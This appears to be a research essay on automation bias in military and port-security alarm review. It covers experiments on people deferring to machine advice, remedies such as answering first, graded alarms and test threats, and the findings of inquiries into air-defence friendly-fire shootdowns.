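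In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it had no access to the answer and disagreed in half of the trials, whether or not the participant was right.

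| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Kept the identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The third row compares each participant's decision on whether to fire with the decision their first identification implied. A reversal meant firing after first identifying civilians, or holding fire after first identifying enemies. Participants who first identified civilians reversed less often than those who first identified enemies, which suggests some reluctance to kill on the machine's advice.

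The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. Online, participants changed 65.1 percent of the identifications contradicted by a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9 percent for a humanlike one. A port would therefore gain little protection by making its warning software look less like a person.

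People deferred to the robot mainly when they were unsure. Students who changed their answer had rated their confidence at 49 percent on average, compared with 66 percent for those who kept it. They were also more likely to change an answer that was wrong. These habits are sensible when the adviser is competent, but participants wrongly believed that the robot was. Those who rated it as more intelligent followed it more often.

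Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty, because it disagreed half of the time. That would have been very difficult. Suppose a participant is right 65 percent of the time and a good adviser is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

0.65 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.38

A good adviser would therefore object in four or five of the 12 trials, and the random robot objected in six. Participants never learned the right answers, and without them nobody could reliably tell the two apart in so few trials. Officers who review alarms often have the same problem. If a patrol finds nothing, the boat may have been harmless or may have left, so the officer learns little about how good the software is.

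Some of the difference from the cadets' results comes from how cases were counted, since Holbrook and colleagues looked only at cases in which the machine disagreed with the person, whereas the rates for cadets and civilians seem to include advice that matched a wrong first answer. The participants also differed, and so, to a large degree, did the evidence available to them. The cadets could compare an aircraft's features with a guide, while the drone operators had only their memory of a symbol that had vanished. The most likely lesson is that people resist a machine's mistakes when they can check the evidence themselves and give way when they can't. This is an inference from comparing the experiments, because none described here varied that factor alone.

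If it is right, an officer with a live camera image of a boat is more like the cadets, while one who sees only a red symbol and a risk level is more like the drone operators.

### Officers' attitudes and serving analysts

Experienced officers might behave differently from students, but research on them has often measured attitudes rather than behavior. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. He randomly varied the purpose, accuracy, autonomy, casualties, regulation and other features to estimate how each affected trust.

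On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust was lowest, at 0.47, when the risk to civilians was greatest. It made no clear difference whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether an adversary used it.

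These officers clearly had reservations, but their stated preference for human control doesn't show that they would exercise it well. An officer can sincerely want a person to make the final decision and still approve every track unchecked at four in the morning. Lushenko notes that the survey didn't reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep. The officers also never had to find an error. One of them wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from strike systems that operate without a human to hold accountable. That requirement can't protect anyone until "accuracy" is defined, because the single sensor in the port example met it and nearly all of its alarms were still false.

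A similar caution applies to *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study that compared robot and human advisers in a military ethical decision. Participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none of those advised by the robot wrote that they had followed it blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better. But people can find a reason for a choice after advice has already influenced them. Researchers can detect that influence only by comparing answers before and after the advice, as the aircraft and drone experiments did.

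Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested four serving image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force in a pilot study of an AI assistant that answers questions from a technical manual. On a ten-question test, the analysts scored eight on average and took 26.5 minutes with the manual. The assistant also scored eight and took 7.1 minutes. The analysts didn't use the assistant, so the pilot can't show whether they would have caught its two wrong answers. Dantas and colleagues plan to compare assisted and unassisted work later.

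The timings suggest that an analyst who looked up every answer in the manual again would lose the 19 minutes saved. Checking only the answers that looked doubtful would miss wrong answers that looked right. The analysts also wrote a full target report by hand and rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7, so they would have a strong incentive to accept a draft that seemed right.

### When real threats are rare

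Participants in aircraft and drone experiments see enemies often, so they expect to find them. In a port, nearly every contact is harmless, and people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking people to search cluttered images for a tool. People missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, about 16 percent when one in ten did, and about 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

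It seems to happen because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Demanding stronger evidence works like raising a detector's threshold, so r and a both rise when threats are rare. A port manager who looks only at how many false alarms an operator rejects would think the operator was improving.

Some of the misses may be mistaken key presses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, because searchers who had pressed "no" thousands of times sometimes pressed it too quickly and noticed at once. Later experiments by Wolfe's group with simulated baggage found that letting people correct their answers didn't remove the effect. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues also found it in newly trained airport screeners, so professional selection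 and initial training don't eliminate it. That study didn't show how much years of experience would help.

The effect gives a port another reason to reduce false alarms before they reach a person. The following calculation assumes, for illustration, that operators reject true alarms at the rates at which people missed tools:

| | One sensor | Two sensors must agree, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
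| Real threats a year | 10 | 10 |
| Threats that raise an alarm | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 8% |
| Assumed share of true alarms that the operator rejects | 30% | 16% |
| Threats that survive the review | 6.7 | 7.6 |

Under the stricter rule, the sensors miss an average of half a threat more each year, but the operator catches enough additional threats to more than make up for it. Without human review, the looser rule would catch more threats, so an engineer who tests only the sensors could choose the wrong rule for the whole system.

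The rates may not apply exactly to operators. An alarm shows an operator where to look, whereas the people in the experiment had to search the whole image. Operators also know that an attack would be a disaster, which might make them more careful. But one real threat in a thousand or more contacts is rarer than any target in the 2005 comparison, and an operator may never see one in their career.

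### A fused display at 3 a.m.

The machine's mistakes can also be rare, so people checking for them face another search for an uncommon target. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong may therefore understate how readily people would accept an occasional mistake from good software.

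Researchers use high error rates to keep the number of trials manageable. A study needs about 384 mistakes to estimate to within five percentage points what share of them people catch. Collecting that many takes fewer than 800 trials if half of the advice is wrong, but about 38,400 if only 1 percent is. At the coastal post where one officer reviewed 120 tracks a night, 38,400 trials would take 320 nights, and someone would still have to establish afterwards which tracks the software had got wrong.

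Who takes part also affects the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the decision and a reason to finish quickly. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker in studies that gave experts a task like their real work, and all four studies that found no bias were in this group. This is some reason for optimism about trained officers, but a tally of studies ignores their size. According to the same survey, many of the studies that found bias also had participants make predictions, which are harder than judgements about what is already there. Officers make a prediction too when they decide whether an approaching boat intends to attack.

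In most of these experiments, including those with the cadets and the drone operators, people gave their own answer first, so the machine's answer could affect the result only by changing their minds. An officer using a fused display usually sees a track that is already labeled, and may never form an independent opinion. The same software may also have processed both the data behind the label and the picture the officer would use to check it. The experiments gave people an image or a memory of their own, so the results can't show how well someone would do without one.

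Removing the software does not immediately make its reviewers independent either. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after the researchers withdrew its help. The bias also spread to ambiguous cases. If the software at a coastal post has been wrongly marking fishing boats as hostile for months, the officers who take over during an outage may do the same. Their errors would then overlap with the software's, so a second opinion from one of them would be a weaker check than it appeared.

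The evidence includes almost nothing on fatigue. The typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and the drone operators judged 12 targets. Neither experiment can show what happens to attention in the sixth hour of a night watch, when the officer is alone with the screen and has seen dozens of harmless contacts. A tired officer might approve whatever appears or dismiss everything as another false alarm, and these have opposite effects on r.

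Laboratory experiments can supply a plausible range for r and some idea of what moves people within it. The drone operators kept their own identification in only 33 to 42 percent of the cases in which the machine disputed it, while the cadets avoided following wrong advice in up to 92 percent of cases. These figures are close to those of the two invented reviewers in the missile-raid example, who rejected 30 and 90 percent of false alarms. The break-even ratio of harms differed by a factor of three between those reviewers, so an organisation that takes its estimate of r from a published experiment could be wrong by that factor about the ratio at which human review is worth the delay.

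## Experiments on making human review work better

If reviewers reject 30 to 90 percent of false alarms depending on conditions, an organisation may be able to raise its own reviewers' rate. Researchers have tried changing what people see, when they see it, how they train and what they are held accountable for. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, including eleven experiments from healthcare and five from national security. They concluded that explaining a machine's advice often fails to stop people from following its mistakes, and that getting people to check the advice more works better.

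These experiments most often measured how frequently people agreed with wrong advice. That measure covers only rejected false alarms (r), so a remedy that made an officer distrust every alarm would score well even though he would also reject more true alarms (a). A port needs data on both kinds of rejection and on how long the remedy takes.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

People who must answer before seeing the machine's verdict have their own judgement to compare with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 online participants, who picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from photographs of meals. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button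 to see it. These three "cognitive forcing" designs were meant to interrupt quick acceptance.

| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, although they still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply a drop from about 72 to 67 percent. At these rates, forcing raises total accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong. The quiet port, where 92 percent of alarms are false, is far above this rough threshold, while the missile raid, where 5 percent are false, is below it, and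 forcing also adds delay.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An officer who finds the extra step tiresome may enter any answer to get past it.

Answering first is also not enough. The drone operators answered first and still usually deferred to the robot when its answer differed from theirs. Romeo and Conti describe a 2023 medical study by Cabitza and colleagues in which radiologists and cardiologists were more accurate if they saw the AI's advice first, but wrong advice also influenced them more. Doctors who answered first sometimes stuck with their own mistakes. For answering first to work in a port, the officer has to be able to judge a contact from the camera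 or radar alone, as a specialist can judge a scan, because otherwise his first answer is a guess.

### Confidence and graded alarms

Engineers usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing anything, which causes many false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the resulting "cry wolf" phenomenon, in which operators respond more slowly or less often. A graded alarm separates likely threats from doubtful ones, so operators can match their effort to the strength of the evidence.

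The best support comes from a 2006 aviation experiment, in which McGuirl and Sarter had 30 flight instructors fly simulated approaches in icing conditions with a decision aid. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence in each case. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and more often reversed a response that wasn't working. However, the pilots could feel within seconds whether a response had worked, and a port officer may never find out. In the meal experiment, showing people the AI's confidence level when it was unsure did no better than giving them an explanation alone.

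The grades also have to be calibrated, which means that about 80 percent of the alarms marked "80 percent" are true. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* shows how hard this can be. It tests software on recorded data from wearable sensors of a kind that could warn a hospital ward when a patient is getting up. With a threshold of 0.70, the software caught 87.0 percent of the movements with 0.7 false alarms an hour. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 raised these figures to 94.1 percent and 4.0 false alarms an hour. A designer could show a red alarm above 0.70 and an amber one between the two thresholds. The amber alarms would catch another 7 percent of the movements but add 3.3 false alarms an hour.

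The software gave few scores in that middle range, so there was little data on whether its amber alarms were calibrated. Yet a nurse's judgement matters most for those alarms. A port with ten real threats a year would need many years to check its own amber alarms. Double-counted reports would also inflate the stated confidence.

### Sensor data and explanations

An officer who sees the raw radar and camera data beside the fused track could notice that the software has given a small boat a ferry's name. The closest tests vary how much a display leaves people to work out for themselves. In a 2023 experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people chose job candidates using an AI dashboard. Those who saw a single matching score checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, though their decisions were no worse.

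In another icing simulation, published in 2001, Sarter and Schroeder gave some pilots a display of the aircraft's condition and others a display of what to do about it. When the information was wrong, both groups did worse than pilots with no aid, and the loss was larger for those given instructions. For a port, this favours a display that reads "small craft, no transponder, closing" over one that reads "engage", if officers can decide from the description as quickly as trained pilots can.

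People may not use the original evidence even when they can see it. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists had the mammograms in front of them along with an AI's suggestions. The very experienced ones classified 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. A raw image probably protects an officer to the extent that he can check it quickly, as the West Point results also suggest, so a clear picture of nets on a deck should help more than a faint sonar trace.

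People can take an AI's explanation as a sign that the system is competent, even though explanations are meant to expose faulty reasoning. Romeo and Conti report a mammography study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists saw heat maps of the image areas that led to the AI's suggestion. The maps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. The over-diagnosis probably occurred because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. On a port camera, a heat map could draw the officer's attention to the engine that the classifier detected and away from the nets that it missed.

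Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with help from an AI, and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard answer easier to check. This fits with the medical results if overreliance depends on the effort of checking. An officer can check "no nets visible on deck" by glancing at the camera, but he has no way to check a list of sensor weights.

### Accountability and practice with failures

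People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for their accuracy. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors with an automated aid. An earlier study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues found no such benefit when the experimenters imposed accountability, but pilots who felt accountable regardless were more likely to double-check. In the hiring experiment, stressing people's responsibility did not significantly increase checking, but telling them the AI could make mistakes did. Romeo and Conti's conclusion that accountability lacks empirical support is too strong, because they reviewed only work published since 2015.

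Pressure can also make people raise alarms more readily without making them better at telling threats from harmless objects. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people who were falsely told they were doing badly gave more false alarms, but their ability to distinguish targets did not change significantly. An officer who expects blame only for missed attacks has a reason to approve every escalation, so a port that wants accurate decisions has to review his wrongful approvals as well as his misses.

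People who practise with failures learn first-hand that the machine can be wrong. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this kind of training in 2008 with 24 participants in a simulated process-control task. Those who had experienced rare failures of the decision aid in training later checked more of its advice, though still not all that they should have. Such training may also lead people to distrust good advice. In a 2022 study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors of overreliance but underestimated what it could do. The practice failures would also have to resemble the real ones, since an officer trained on sea clutter may not recognise a false transponder signal.

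### Test threats in the live stream

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so one response is to show them targets more often. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into pictures of passengers' bags. A screener who detects one of these images learns at once that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require the system, and they warn that unrealistic images could make it less effective.

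Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle on students who searched for letters, such as a T among Ls. Each target appeared in one in ten real displays. Adding extra displays that always contained a target raised detection of targets in the real displays from 68.0 to 75.6 percent in one experiment and from 68.7 to 74.4 percent in another. False alarms did not increase. In three of the four experiments, students took 5 to 8 percent longer to decide that no target was present, and the extra displays also took time.

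The benefit depended on which targets the tests contained. When students searched for both T and O but the tests contained only one of them, detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in tests, which may explain the result. Similarly, a port whose tests included only fast rubber boats might not help its officers notice a swimmer or a slow barge.

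In the first experiment, the tests raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 percent. The port's two-sensor rule produces 117 alarms a year, nine of them true. To reach 25 percent, the port would need to add 27 test alarms a year, about one a fortnight. With a single sensor, it would need about 324, nearly one a day. The students saw a test every few displays, so we can't tell from the experiment whether one a fortnight is enough.

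Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, which is encouraging but hard to judge because US performance data are secret. A port would also have to keep a test alarm from sending out a real patrol or reaching a gun, and tell the officer it was a test soon enough that they don't neglect a real boat. With 27 tests a year, three out of four threats that looked genuine would be tests, and officers might start to treat real ones as exercises.

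### A second reviewer

If one person catches 70 percent of errors, two people who work independently should catch 91 percent, by the same multiplication as for two sensors. Two officers who look at the same fused display are not independent in this sense, even if they never speak. Let q be the chance that an officer approves a particular false alarm, given what the display shows. The chance that both approve it is q². Averaged over all false alarms:

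chance that both approve = (average q)² + variance of q

The variance is zero only if every false alarm is equally convincing. Suppose that 8 percent of false alarms come from fusion errors that the display hides, so every officer approves them, and that each officer approves 2.2 percent of the rest. Each officer then approves 10 percent of all false alarms, and 8 percent get approval from both officers. If the officers' errors were independent, that figure would be 1 percent. Adding more officers at the same display would not reduce it below 8 percent.

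The table applies these rates to the port's 108 false and nine true alarms a year. It assumes that each officer wrongly rejects 10 percent of true alarms, independently of the other, and that a patrol sails only if everyone consulted approves.

| | False alarms approved a year | Real threats rejected a year |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| Two officers with separate evidence | 1.1 | 1.7 |
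| Two officers with the same display | 8.7 | 1.7 |

When both officers use the same display, the second officer's veto prevents about two wasted patrols but causes nearly one real threat to be rejected. If either officer could send the patrol, the port would approve about 13 false alarms but reject only one real threat in ten years. A second officer on a shared display is therefore more useful for catching missed threats than for blocking false alarms. This does not help when the decision is whether to fire a gun, because a wrongful approval can kill someone.

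Experiments on double review give mixed results. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search simulated mammograms for a rare letter. Individuals found 40 percent of the targets. Pairs whose members could not see each other's marks found 71 percent between them, slightly more than the 64 percent expected from two independent individuals, but false alarms rose from 1.6 to 3.0 per 320 images. The members of a pair only believed they were connected, and Cymek combined their answers afterwards.

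In a second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors, but they were not significantly quicker than people working alone. The marks were always correct until they stopped in the last quarter, so the experiment tested whether second inspectors would find unmarked targets, but not whether they would reject a false mark. Accepting a false mark is the error that matters most when a display labels a fishing boat as hostile.

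Having two people monitor automation together may not catch more problems than having one. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. Cymek also cites a chemical plant simulation in which people working in pairs each checked so much less that the pair checked no more in total than one person working alone. In real mammography, some studies of double reading, where two people read each scan, found a small gain in cancer detection. Others found no gain, or a gain outweighed by false alarms.

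Software can also take the place of one of two human reviewers, as in medical screening. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, software and a person each read eye photographs, and another reader settled disagreements. This reduced the human workload compared with two human readers, with similar accuracy in some settings. A port could do the same by having one officer judge the camera image without seeing the software's label. This would work only if the officer's mistakes differed from the software's and someone had time to settle disagreements.

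### When there are ten seconds

An officer who has ten seconds to decide has no time for a 30-second wait, a written explanation, or a second review that starts after the first. In the mammogram experiment, a single inspection took seven to nine seconds, so two in a row would take more than ten. Two officers could review at the same time, but if each had an independent 80 percent chance of finishing in time, the chance that both would finish in time is only 64 percent.

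An officer can make an initial judgement within ten seconds if the image is simple, since people in the nine-country survey had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. Reconsidering that judgement in the time left is harder. Romeo and Conti report an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people relied more on the AI's suggestion when they had less time for the final decision. It may be better to skip reconsideration and have the officer judge one unlabelled image, with the system acting only if he and the software both classify the contact as a threat. No experiment described here tested that arrangement under a ten-second limit.

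A colour that indicates confidence takes almost no time to read, provided that the grades are calibrated. Accountability, test threats and training that includes failures take effect before the review, so they use none of its ten seconds. Test threats have the closest precedent, because airport screeners also decide within seconds whether a bag is harmless, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes.

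A last-second human correction can make things worse. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot can still refuse to launch. Similarly, an officer who has no time to read even one image can still decide beforehand whether to switch the gun on.

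## Air defence shootdowns and what the inquiries found

Accident inquiries show how trained crews used a computer-generated air picture when they had live missiles and believed they were under attack. In almost every well-documented case, a person gave the order to fire. The software was wrong in some cases and right in others, so not all of them illustrate over-reliance on it.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

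On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft, helps to classify them and matches them to weapons. Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and climbed towards the ship. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, the captain decided to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

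Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, notes that Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy's inquiry, the Fogarty report, also found that the ship's recordings contained only a civilian transponder code, although a sailor had reported a military one.

The official investigators attributed the shootdown to stress, concluding that the crew had unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit the attack they expected. The crew had received intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another US ship, the Stark. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat the case as an example of bias against automation. They say that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian,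 while Ding says only that the system's altitude data were accurate.

The report of a descent may also have come from a mix-up of track numbers. The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same airliner under a different number. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis may have replaced Vincennes's number, 4474, with the number from Sides, 4131. Moments later the Vincennes crew asked for an update on 4474, which the system had by then given to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If this is right, the crew received accurate data about the descent of the wrong aircraft.

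Someone may also have misread the airliner's distance, which fell as it came nearer, as its altitude. The display made such a mistake hard to notice because it showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a gun battle. So although the crew acted against correct data in the ship's computer, the people at the consoles may not have knowingly rejected it.

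### Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries, which fire missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between these dates, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16, whose pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery.

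In the Tornado case, the Patriot software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery therefore appeared to be the target, and its crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's transponder did not identify it as friendly, and the Patriot crew lacked sufficient training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the loss, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

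The British inquiry found that the classification rules were generic and did not reflect the threats in Iraq, and that the crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. It also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. The review condition set out earlier treats delay only as a drawback, but here a short delay would have brought new evidence. Waiting would still have been risky for a crew that believed a missile was coming at them.

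Testers had found before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Ding cites Paul Scharre's finding that nobody corrected the problem or added it to operator training.

After the Tornado loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until someone changed the launchers' status. Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the second shootdown happened anyway. A battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce such "ghost tracks". Headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to ready as a preparation, but the battery was still in automatic engagement mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers became available.

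Standby, which was supposed to put a person back in the loop, ensured that no missile could launch without a human act. But the people who carried out that act did not understand it as a decision to fire. The change also did not fix the software's errors.

A Defense Science Board task force, which reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon in 2005, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks on areas that Patriot defended. There were therefore more than 4,500 friendly sorties for every attack. The Army had set up the system for heavy missile raids, but the ratio in Iraq was closer to that of the quiet port. The two losses amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties.

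Ding counts three of Patriot's 12 engagements, or 25 percent, as friendly fire. One of the three must be the F-16 case, in which the battery locked on but only the aircraft fired. Without it, two of 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft.

### Ukraine International flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Its forces were on high alert, but the government had not closed the airspace.

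Iran's accident investigators gave this sequence of events in their 2021 final report. The crew of a mobile Tor missile launcher moved the vehicle that night and did not realign it properly, so the directions it displayed were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport on a normal route therefore appeared on the screen as an object approaching from another direction. The operator classified it as a threat and tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through. The rules required him to hold fire unless he had approval, but he launched a missile anyway, and a second about half a minute later. The first exploded near the aircraft less than three minutes after takeoff.

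A second sensor with its own, correct alignment would have placed the aircraft somewhere else, and the disagreement could have exposed the fault. A call to anyone who knew the departure schedule might also have exposed it. A second radar that only confirmed an object was there would not have helped, because the first had detected a real object and measured its movement.

The rules required the command centre's consent to fire, but the launcher could fire without it. The safeguard therefore depended on one frightened person obeying the rules when he may have thought that waiting would get people killed. Losing the connection should have meant no launch, but it left him to decide alone.

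Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, had its own forensic team review the evidence. The team found no sign that Iran had planned the shootdown and thought the operator had probably acted alone. But it blamed officials above him for creating the situation, and it rejected the Iranian account as misleading and superficial. The sequence above comes largely from Iran, which shot down the aircraft and denied it for three days, so details such as the failed message may be unreliable.

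### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

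Several sources of identification had failed or weakened by then. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes faults in the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft's transponder. One fault left old returns on the display, and the crew could be looking at them without knowing they were old. Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that its helicopter could land. The early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

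The people on watch were also wrong about where the jets were. Houthi forces in Yemen had answered a US strike with drones and missiles sooner than expected, and commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. Gettysburg's captain later said this had surprised him. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned, and observers on the ship came to believe that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

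The watch then changed. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, and the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. A missing friendly reply suggests an enemy only to operators who think the equipment works. The crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, like those the Houthis had been firing, and the captain decided to shoot.

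The ship fired its second missile about a minute after the first. Just after the first engagement, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols where the target, thought to be a missile, had been, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave any order to hold or cease fire.

The investigation concluded that the captain's decision was imprudent and that people at several levels could have prevented it, according to Task & Purpose. It judged him against all the information he had available, but also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Gettysburg had rejoined the strike group only three days earlier and had operated with it on seven of the previous 45 days. The U.S. Navy's public summary attributes the misidentification to too little joint training,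 weak cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members challenging doubtful decisions) on the cruiser.

The Navy relieved the captain about a month after the incident. Investigators recorded that the aircrew had been upset by an apparent lack of accountability and of action to prevent a recurrence. The Navy redacted the names and punishments of those it held responsible, so outsiders can't tell how far accountability went beyond the ship.

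### The war with Iran in 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US military command for the region, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

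That wording suggests a ground battery, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported a day later that a Kuwaiti fighter was the leading suspect. If so, a pilot shot down the F-15s, and the case is weak evidence about automated missile batteries. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that pilots normally query the other aircraft's transponder and, if they get no friendly reply, identify it by eye. He found the incident perplexing because an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft.

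The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause. The New Lines article uses the incident to warn about AI, but neither CENTCOM's statement nor the October list attributes it even partly to software. Kuwait may not be the war's only friendly-fire case. i24NEWS's *US F-16 likely shot down by Iranian missile near Hormuz* (2026) reports that Iran's military blamed the F-16's loss on US friendly fire, while a semi-official Iranian news agency credited Iran's own air defences.

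### How the Army and the Navy treated similar systems

Patriot and Aegis offer similar degrees of automation, so comparing how the US Army and Navy use them gives a rough indication of how organisations shape operators' reliance on automation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita made this comparison for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The first three rows of the table show how closely the two systems' functions match.

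| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
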